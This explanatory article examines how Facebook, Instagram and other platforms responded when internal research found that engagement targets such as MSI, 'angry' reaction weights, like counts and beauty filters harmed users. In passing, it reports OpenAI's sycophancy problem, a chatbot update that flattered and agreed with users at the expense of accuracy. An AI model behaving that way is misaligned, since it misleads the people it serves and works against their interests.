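# When a company's own research finds that its optimisation target harms users

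## What is an optimisation target, and how does a company learn that it does harm?

An optimisation target is a measured quantity that a company directs a ranking system, a trained model or a product team to increase. For a social media platform, the target may be the number of comments under posts or the return rate, the share of users who come back daily or weekly. For a chatbot, it may be the share of answers that users give a thumbs-up. Companies use such quantities because software can measure them within days for millions of people.

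Sometimes a company's own staff report that a target the company is using harms the product's users. The documented cases involve Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Some companies changed the target, some kept it, and some ended the research. Much of the record comes from leaks and lawsuits, so outsiders see only some of the documents, and even an accurate quotation from an internal memo may leave out a colleague's written objection.

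### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening an app. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by Facebook employees, describes how the company orders that list. The system first collects the posts waiting for a user, which may number more than a thousand, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Heavier machine-learning models then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass mixes the content types so that the user does not get several videos in a row.

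The combining step is simple arithmetic. X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, gave the formula in the notes to its published code:

score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, and blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower.

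Suppose a friend's holiday photograph and an accusation against a politician compete for the top place in one user's feed. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Accusation | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

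For the same user and posts, raising the comment weight from 2 to 10 moves the accusation above the photograph. The two posts tie at a weight of 5, where both score 0.40.

Ratios of this size occur in practice. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer blog's reading of X's code as of August 2026, puts the weight on a reply at ten times that on a like. Replies are much rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score, so this ratio does not prove that replies dominate the feed.

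Platforms change their weights often. Twitter kept its weights in a separate file for that reason when it published its formula in 2023, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Narayanan said most major platforms use this standard method. The best-known weights are those behind Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI), a score of likes, comments, shares and other actions that the company set its feed to increase from 2018. Chatbot developers make a comparable choice when they weight reward signals, the ratings that steer a model during training.

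The weights are only one place where a target can sit. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and separated four levels:

- goals for a whole company or team, such as daily users or revenue
- goals that a team pursues over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a group of users who did not receive the team's new features
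- measures that decide whether a single change launches, usually after a test of one to two weeks
- terms and weights inside the ranking formula.

A company can truthfully say that its platform's formula contains no term for time spent, even if its teams launch the changes that raise time spent.

### Targets as proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. According to Lada and colleagues, Facebook's stated aim was long-term value for its users. To estimate it, the company surveyed people on whether a post was worth their time, and gave more weight to the actions that were associated with favourable answers. The feed therefore ranked posts by predicted actions, using those actions as a proxy for survey answers and the answers as a proxy for value, and each step can lose some of what the company meant to measure.

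Companies sometimes replace proxies that work badly. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by clicks, which a misleading title can attract. It then switched to a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that users returned more often in the long run.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out three possible results of pushing a proxy for the real goal ever higher: the goal keeps improving, stops improving, or gets worse. Roughly, the result depends on whether the highest proxy scores come from the goal itself or from error in the proxy.

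Engagement, the recorded activity of users, has an obvious error of this kind, because people comment both on things that delight them and on things that make them angry. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote publicly in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of the same problem on X, in which researchers surveyed 715 users about their values and compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed chosen by X's algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that fitted them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly confirmed that the feed had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true", according to 404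 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. A conflict with users' stated values also does not by itself show harm, since many people want to know what their opponents think.

### From an idea to a launch

Product teams build the changes and are usually expected to raise a metric. Other employees study well-being and safety. They survey and interview users, build software that detects harassment or misinformation, and write up their findings. If the two groups meet at all, it is in the process for deciding whether to release a change.

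That process centres on the A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a different version of the product and compares the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 15 platforms and found that those with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Tests last from three days to three months. No executive can look at that many results, so companies rely on standard rules for most of them.

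*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules Spotify uses to recommend what to ship. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve. Spotify also names guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves the target. If podcast listening is the guardrail, the test has to produce evidence that any loss is smaller than the limit. Spotify then checks for significant declines in any of the metrics and for faults in the experiment itself.

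Guardrails protect only what a company has chosen to measure, and a log of clicks does not record sleep or self-esteem. They also allow small losses, which can add up. Under a 1% limit, a change that reduces podcast listening by 0.5% can pass, and ten such changes in a row would reduce it by about 5%.

Launch review is the internal step at which a company approves, alters or refuses a change. Sigerson and colleagues report that measured effects are one input among several, alongside judgements of drawbacks and benefits that the metrics miss. Companies have published much less about these judgements than about their statistics. *AgentX* (2026) gives one of the more explicit descriptions. It covers an automated system that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses to invent and test changes to its feed. A severe loss on a guardrail blocks a change outright. A moderate loss sends it to human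 reviewers, who can make an exception if the gain is large enough.

Chatbots go through a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's steps at the time: automated tests of ability and behaviour, long conversations between the model and expert staff, safety checks, and finally an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety checks could stop a launch. After a failed update, OpenAI promised that problems with personality and general behaviour could formally stop one too.

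Disputes that the rules cannot settle go to executives. These are typically about a change that raises the target but lowers something else, or about a proposal to alter the target itself. A finding about harm often reaches executives as one of these disputes, because acting on it would require a product team to give up part of its goal.

### The kinds of internal evidence

Companies learn about harm from five main kinds of evidence:

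- User surveys show how many people report an experience, such as bullying, and whether the number is rising.
- Interviews and complaints show how people describe a problem and what they blame for it, including problems that nobody had thought to count.
- Correlations in logs show which posts, users and behaviours go together, without showing which causes which.
- A/B tests show whether a particular change causes a difference in the things that the company measures during the test.
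- Long-running comparison groups, whose members go without a change for months or years, show whether an effect lasts, fades or reverses.

Surveys can pick up harms that software misses. An automated detector can analyse the words of a message, but it has little information about the history between sender and recipient, which may be what makes the message threatening. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly asked users of both platforms what they had encountered in the past seven days, from bullying and nudity to misinformation.

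Logs of user behaviour are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are also easy to misinterpret. Metz's 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, draws on documents disclosed by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. It describes an internal memo from November 2018 reporting that posts linking to the news site BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that other publishers had the same problem. The negative comments may have drawn the clicks, or divisive stories may have drawn both the clicks and the negative comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company continually refines its formula in response to research and user feedback. Sigerson and colleagues cite a stronger warning from the music service Pandora, which compared statistical analysis of ordinary records with the results of a 21-month experiment on advertising. The analysis was often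 wrong about the size of the long-term effect and sometimes about its direction.

A/B tests remove that problem, but most of them end early. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and similar material. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would have favoured the worse feed. Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted think such reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the experts said reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to content quality, where many questions about harm also arise. These results also all concern activity, and a product can harm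 people without changing how much they use it.

An average can also hide a concentrated effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. A test that compares viewers will also miss much of how a change affects the people who write posts. According to another internal note that Metz described, several European political parties told Facebook that its 2018 feed change had pushed them towards negative campaigning. A party writes for its whole audience, so giving some voters a different feed for two weeks would hardly change what the party posts.

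### Four degrees of knowledge

Accusations that a company "knew" about a harm run together four situations.

The company may not know about the harm because it didn't measure it in its tests or ask about it in surveys. It went ahead with the launch because the results it did measure were good. This ignorance can be negligent, particularly if the harm was easy to foresee.

A company may suspect the harm without confirming it, when employees raise the possibility but nobody runs a study to test it. OpenAI says that for a while before its April 2025 update, its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The company's launch process had no test for it.

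In other cases, researchers documented a harm and colleagues disputed the finding, perhaps arguing that the sample was small, the correlation had another cause, or the effect was too slight to matter. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses, so such objections can be sincere and correct, but they can also be convenient. It helps to ask whether the company then ran the experiment that could have settled the argument.

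Finally, the company may have documented the harm and accepted the finding, meaning that people with the authority to change the target received the evidence, believed it and kept the target anyway. The word "knowingly" is accurate only in this situation, which the record establishes in some cases but not in others.

The same company can also move from one situation to another over time, and its employees can be in different situations at once. A memo proves what its author had concluded when they wrote it, but showing that an executive knew requires further evidence, such as a reply, meeting minutes or sworn testimony.

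## What did Facebook do when its researchers found that its feed metric rewarded anger?

Most of what outsiders know about this case comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team. In 2021 she disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents, which reached the US securities regulator, Congress and the press. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the ones that the news site Gizmodo has since published. According to Fortune, Facebook objected that nobody could draw fair conclusions from "a curated selection out of millions of documents". Haugen did choose which documents to disclose, and staff whose job was to look for harm wrote many of them.

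### The fall in posting and the new score

Throughout 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook than before. They had also been posting less of their own news and photographs for years, and nothing the company tried seemed to stop the decline. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the documents, reports that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave altogether. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect that the cause was the amount of video and other professionally made content in the feed.

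Facebook's remedy was a new target. According to an internal note of December 2017 that Metz describes, staff built the first version of MSI in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also examined experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people post when they get a response. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these points:

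| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like. The points did not depend on tone, so an insult earned as much as a condolence of the same length. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the document mentioned no survey about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.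 She also said the company had run three tests of the scale before launch.

Zuckerberg publicly presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He wrote in January 2018 that research suggested passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Internally, staff also discussed the business goal of reversing the decline in engagement. An employee combined the two motives in a training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

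Time on the platform fell. But the drop in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook daily mostly improved in tests run in August 2018, according to memos that Hagey and Horwitz saw. When Haugen accused the company of putting profit first, Zuckerberg, in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, pointed to the lost time and asked whether a company focused on profit would have accepted it. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a research note of November 2019 credited MSI with gains in daily users and revenue. The company had given up time on the platform but gained on other measures that mattered to it.

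### Complaints that outrage paid

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

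Facebook's researchers looked into the complaint. One reported in a November 2018 memo that negative comments and clicks went together at BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains, and warned that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

Two researchers described the European parties' similar complaints in an internal report of April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had pushed its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Poland spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard much the same from parties in Taiwan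 and India.

This evidence comes from interviews, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. A party that has turned nasty has good reason to blame the platform, but these parties were admitting to conduct that reflects badly on them, and they did so in countries with very different politics. Figures from outside Facebook are inconclusive. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a comparison of local US party pages on Facebook and Twitter. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had jumped on Facebook but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

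In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Its researchers also found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares". According to one memo, users did find posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy. But for public content, a team of data scientists concluded that "our approach has had unhealthy side effects", particularly in politics and news.

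Facebook adjusted the target much faster when it hurt growth than when it drew complaints about outrage. In April 2018, three months after the launch, the company found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, according to the November 2019 note, it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

### The earlier work on division

Some Facebook staff were studying division before MSI existed. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) describe this work in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, drawing on documents and interviews with people involved. In 2016 the researcher Monica Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook, and that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. During 2017 and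 2018 a task force called Common Ground and several new "integrity teams" looked for remedies. A slide from a 2018 presentation to senior executives read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

The staff's ideas included letting the moderators of a parenting group move a quarrel about vaccines into a temporary subgroup, and recommending a wider range of groups. They did not propose to change anyone's opinions. The Common Ground team warned that such measures might lower engagement. It called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require the company to "take a moral stance".

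Facebook's response is best documented for "Sparing Sharing", a proposal to reduce the spread of posts that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Under Facebook's metrics, someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some appeared on the platform for up to 20 hours a day. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, wanted the change, but Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected that it would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. The dispute went up to Zuckerberg, who told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%, according to people briefed on the meeting. They said he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again.

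Sparing Sharing survived, but negative reviews by the policy team ended work on a system for classifying highly polarised content. The review process, which staff called "Eat Your Veggies", also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait. The process required the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments to approve every significant new integrity change to the ranking. An internal Facebook document on political influence likewise describes policy staff as usual reviewers of significant algorithm changes. In September 2018 managers told the feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value", and Common Ground later disbanded.

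The changes met political objections as well as concerns about lost engagement. Staff had found more far-right than far-left publishers and accounts of the kind they were targeting, so even neutral rules against clickbait affected conservative content more, at a time when Republicans were accusing Facebook of bias. Kaplan told the Journal that executives had approved some of the changes and that he had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the others. Uribe left the company, frustrated by what he saw as its narrow focus on American politics.

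The day after the article appeared, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied for the company in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He wrote that the Journal had picked out isolated initiatives and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. The first remedy he listed was the 2018 feed change, which had put posts from friends and family ahead of news. By then, Facebook's researchers had been reporting for more than a year that parties and publishers blamed that change for rewarding negativity. Both accounts could be accurate, since a feed can show less news overall while still rewarding the angriest news.

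### The proposal to stop rewarding predicted reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author, and wrote that harmful posts could spread this way before Facebook could catch them. Colleagues later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". The formula's ordinary terms predicted what a user would do on seeing a post. Downstream MSI added a prediction of how much people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again, so a post could rise in someone's feed because strangers several steps away were likely to respond to it.

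If this term were removed, people could still share whatever they liked, but the feed would no longer favour posts for their expected spread. In early tests on civic and health content, reducing the term also reduced the spread of false posts. These tests are stronger evidence than the correlations and interviews because staff changed the formula and measured the result. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020.

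Facebook's internal document *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a practical weakness in limiting the removal to two categories. Software had to recognise a post as civic before the rule could apply, and in many countries at risk of violence it often failed. The team therefore planned to test removing the term for all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The month-long experiment would cover 4% of users, with 3% split between this change and two other ways of slowing reshares, and 1% as a control group. The team would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions.

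Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, took the wider proposal to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues about the briefing, Stepanov wrote that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". Stepanov added that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI thus served as a guardrail metric, so the proposal could be rejected for lowering MSI even if it reduced misinformation.

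Haugen told the Senate that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020", Good Morning America reported. The memo supports her claim about a general removal, but it also records a willingness to test. The company had already made the change for civic and health content and was making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to Gizmodo, Haugen's lawyers also alleged in a complaint to the securities regulator that Zuckerberg had misled investors in 2018 by saying that Facebook would emphasise meaningful interactions over engagement.

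Stepanov's memo comes closest of all the feed documents to showing that an executive accepted a finding and kept the target anyway. In the published passages, Zuckerberg's condition concerns the loss in MSI, and he does not dispute that the change would reduce harmful content. But the memo is a subordinate's summary of a conversation, and Zuckerberg may have had doubts that Stepanov left out.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw ranking, responded for Facebook that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team exists to find the problems and reduce them. But in 2019 a data scientist had found a flaw in one of that team's main tools, which demoted harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but the formula had no upper limit and a few posts scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after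 the cut.

### The weight of the "angry" reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016, among them "love" and "angry". In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, published in the Washington Post, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used Haugen's documents to trace Facebook's later decisions about how much weight to give the "angry" reaction.

| Date | Weight of "angry" (a like = 1) | Other reactions |
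|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Same weight as "angry" |
| 2018 | 4 | Same weight as "angry" |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Same weight as "angry" |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

At the start, one employee warned that favouring controversial posts could bring more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Meanwhile, Zuckerberg suggested in a public comment that people could use the angry face to show they disliked something, although doing so made the feed show them more of it.

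By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Proposals to weight each reaction separately circulated from July that year, including one that would have given "angry" a weight of zero. Facebook stopped the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". So the recorded objection was to Facebook judging its users' emotions. One employee had called anger a "core human emotion", and another had noted that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

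Further research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 in 2020 and set "angry" to zero that September. In the July 2020 proposal that Metz describes, staff also consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not fall, according to one of the documents. If that result held, by 2020 the weight was exposing people to harmful posts without increasing their activity on Facebook. An A/B test could have shown this earlier and avoided much of the argument between the two sides.

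Similar repairs could still reduce engagement. The last step cut the weight of "angry" from 1.5 to zero, which is little evidence of how a cut from 5 would have affected engagement in 2017. Facebook also changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, so the improvement may not be due to the "angry" change alone. Reshares and comments were also much more important to MSI than this one reaction, so the result cannot show how removing downstream MSI everywhere would have affected engagement.

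Critics said the Post's article exaggerated the importance of anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that "angry" was the least used reaction and that people chose "love" at least 25 times as often. A 2020 document gives weekly totals of 429 million "angry" reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even with "angry" and "love" weighted at 5 and likes at 1, "angry" would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. This fairly corrects the idea that anger dominated the whole feed, but the researchers were concerned with particular posts, and angry reactions can be common on a false story about vaccines even if they are rare overall.

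### Facebook's defence and the later changes

Facebook kept defending the purpose of MSI. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said it aimed to favour posts that inspire conversations between family and friends, and the company repeatedly stressed that it kept refining the formula. In October 2021 it sent staff a memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, which says the change was based on research on well-being and attributes polarisation to other causes. According to the memo, polarisation began to rise in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where many people use Facebook. Facebook (2021) added in a research post that political content was only 6% of what people saw on its services at the height of the 2020 election.

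These points answer the accusation that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. The researchers made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded posts that provoked anger, and that publishers and parties had noticed. That would still be true if polarisation had many older causes. The staff memo even concedes part of the researchers' claim by acknowledging that the 2018 change made people more likely to come across posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

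For politics, the company eventually did much of what the researchers had asked. The public log kept by Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, records the steps:

- In February 2021 Facebook began testing a reduction in political content for a small percentage of users in a few countries.
- In August 2021 it expanded some tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to the likelihood of negative feedback.
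- In July 2022 it applied the lower weights for comments and shares worldwide.
- In April 2023 it reported a continuing move from engagement towards survey answers about what people find informative or worth their time.

Backstrom told the Journal that the company had acted because the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The data scientists had made a similar argument two years earlier. This time Facebook also had evidence from users, who said in tests that they saw less content they did not find valuable. However, the stated purpose was to show people less politics, and the log contains no results for anger or misinformation. By the company's own count, political posts made up less than 3% of what people saw, so the new weights did not affect most of the feed.

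In January 2025 Meta announced that it was revising its approach to political content again, and users can now choose how much of it they see. Little else about the current feed is public, and Meta's description of it mentions thousands of signals and personalised predictions but does not list the weights. In 2021 Facebook said it withheld such details because people with bad intentions might use them as a playbook. Lever confirmed that year that the "angry" reaction still had a weight of zero. Outsiders cannot check whether it still does, or whether posts outside politics and health still rise in the feed because the system predicts that strangers will share them.

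## What did Instagram and TikTok do with their research on teenagers?

Haugen's documents also contained 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health, most of them about Instagram. Lawsuits by US states have since added internal emails and reports from TikTok and Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021). Most of this later material comes from the states' complaints, which are allegations and use quotations the states chose to help their case.

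### Body image

The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an internal Instagram slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The slide summarised a survey of 22,410 people aged 13 and over in the United States, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and India.

Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments beside them, explains how the survey worked. For each of six problems, chosen at random from a list of 22 such as loneliness or poor sleep, people said whether they had experienced it anywhere in the past 30 days. Those who said yes to at least one then answered further questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

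The headline figure therefore covers only girls who had already reported a problem with body image. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across the six countries answered that part. Of these, about 32% said Instagram made the problem worse, 45.5% said it made no difference, and 22% said it made the problem better. If, hypothetically, half of all teenage girls had such a problem, the 32% would be 16% of all teenage girls.

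Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, made this objection in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. She added that on the other 11 problems in the slide, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said Instagram made things better and 13% said it made them worse. The company also called the causal wording of its researchers' headline "myopic", because the survey had only asked people for their impressions.

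Some independent researchers agreed. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the work was not peer-reviewed or designed to be nationally representative. The psychologist Candice Odgers described the results of the large published studies on young people and media as "mostly null." The company's sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

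The objection is correct about the slide, but it does not discredit the company's larger surveys. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper, summarises all 19 studies. One surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries and did not limit its questions to those who already felt bad. In that survey, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts on Instagram that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. In another survey, of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India, the share of girls who often felt this way was also 37%. These figures have a better denominator and far more respondents than those on the slide. They still cannot show whether girls would feel better without Instagram. That requires an experiment such as Project Mercury, Meta's deactivation study.

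In March 2021 the researchers also reported that seeing posts about fashion, beauty, relationships and certain pop stars was associated with feeling worse, and that these subjects made up about a third of what teenage girls saw. They suggested that the recommendation system steer people towards other subjects after they had viewed a lot of these posts. They also suggested ranking the posts lower in Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts, and in Reels, its short videos.

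Publicly, the company pointed to other measures, including well-being guides and a dedicated way to report posts about eating disorders. It said it was also considering ways to intervene when someone dwelt on certain content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Journal he was proud of the research. He said some features could harm some young users but were not easy to fix.

Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023), the state's complaint against Meta, alleges that Meta's staff estimated the share of sensitive posts above which most teenage girls compared their own looks unfavourably with others', and found that about 70% of girls saw more than that. The state also alleges that Meta did not change its algorithm in response, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet document.

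A later internal study suggests that the problem persisted. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reports that teenagers who often felt worse about their bodies because of Instagram saw significantly more posts that the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent" than other teenagers did. The posts may have made them unhappy, or teenagers who were already unhappy may have been shown more of these posts because they lingered on them. Even in the second case, the feed would be showing more of this material to the teenagers least able to cope with it.

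### Hidden like counts

Instagram's staff found that many teenagers worried about how many likes their posts would get. Of those who had started a post and abandoned it, 70% said they felt anxious or stressed when deciding whether to post. Instagram's "Project Daisy" hid the number of likes on a post from everyone but its author.

From 14 November to 25 December 2019 Instagram gave this version to 12% of its monthly users. It also surveyed people with and without the change, before the test and again in the third and seventh weeks. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reproduces the results, of which these concern younger users:

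| Measure | Like counts visible | Like counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Likes given | Baseline | 1.0% lower |
| Comments | Baseline | 2.7% lower |
| Time spent | Baseline | No clear change |
| How good they felt looking at their feed (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much they cared about their own likes (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often they compared their likes with others' (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.44 |
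| How easily they could see which posts were popular (1 to 5) | 3.51 | 3.34 |

In the survey scores from the seventh week, young people paid slightly less attention to likes, but they felt no better while using the app and no more connected to others. None of the questions was directly about anxiety, the feeling that had prompted the project, so the test gave no evidence that the change relieved it. A later analysis found that hiding the counts reduced negative comparison with other people by 2%. Instagram's revenue from users of all ages fell by about 1%, with a margin of error almost as large.

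The researchers tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram but called it "a judgment call". One of their main arguments was that policymakers, journalists and academics had responded very favourably. The documents also list improving the company's reputation among the project's aims. Meta had tested the idea on Facebook in Australia, but the researchers advised against launching it on that platform because few of its users worried much about likes.

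Instagram did not launch the change in March 2020 as planned. A follow-up document included an option to block it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. Massachusetts alleges that researchers recommended it again that October, and quotes an employee who called it "one of the clearest things" Meta could do about social comparison. The state says that Meta instead stopped funding the team, and that the real reasons were the effect on time spent on the platform and "non-trivial revenue impacts".

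In May 2021 Instagram let users hide like counts but left them visible by default. It explained that people and experts had found hiding them "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". According to an internal document from that August, quoted in the complaint, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they were visible by default, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The default therefore made a large difference, as the researchers had warned. But the same figures imply that about 65% of people turned the counts back on, so Instagram had grounds for saying that many users wanted them.

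The test results do not clearly favour hiding like counts, even setting aside the lost revenue. The benefit was small, and users lost information that they used to decide what to look at. Instagram's decision to show the counts by default to teenagers, who were the reason for the project, is harder to defend. It could have hidden the counts from them by default and let them turn the counts back on.

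### Cosmetic-surgery filters

Some Instagram filters alter a photograph or video to imitate the results of cosmetic surgery. By late 2019 Meta had temporarily banned these filters. In November that year Margaret Gould Stewart, its vice president of product design, asked senior colleagues to support banning them permanently on both Instagram and Facebook. The main source for what happened next is emails that the states quote in their complaints.

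Staff consulted 21 outside experts, who generally agreed that the filters were concerning, especially for girls, young people and those with a history of mental illness. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, wrote that teenage girls were by far the main users. She thought the company was "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", a disorder in which people fixate on slight or imagined flaws in their appearance. Vishal Shah, Instagram's vice president of product, also favoured a ban, while acknowledging that it would affect the app's usage figures.

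Zuckerberg was due to discuss the proposal on 2 April 2020, but the Washington State Attorney General's Office, which also sued Meta, says he cancelled the meeting. According to the Massachusetts complaint, he rejected the proposed ban by email the day before the meeting was due and told staff to relax the temporary one. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (Aarons and Mekelburg, 2023) reported from the lawsuit that he also thought a ban would be paternalistic. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but added, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks."

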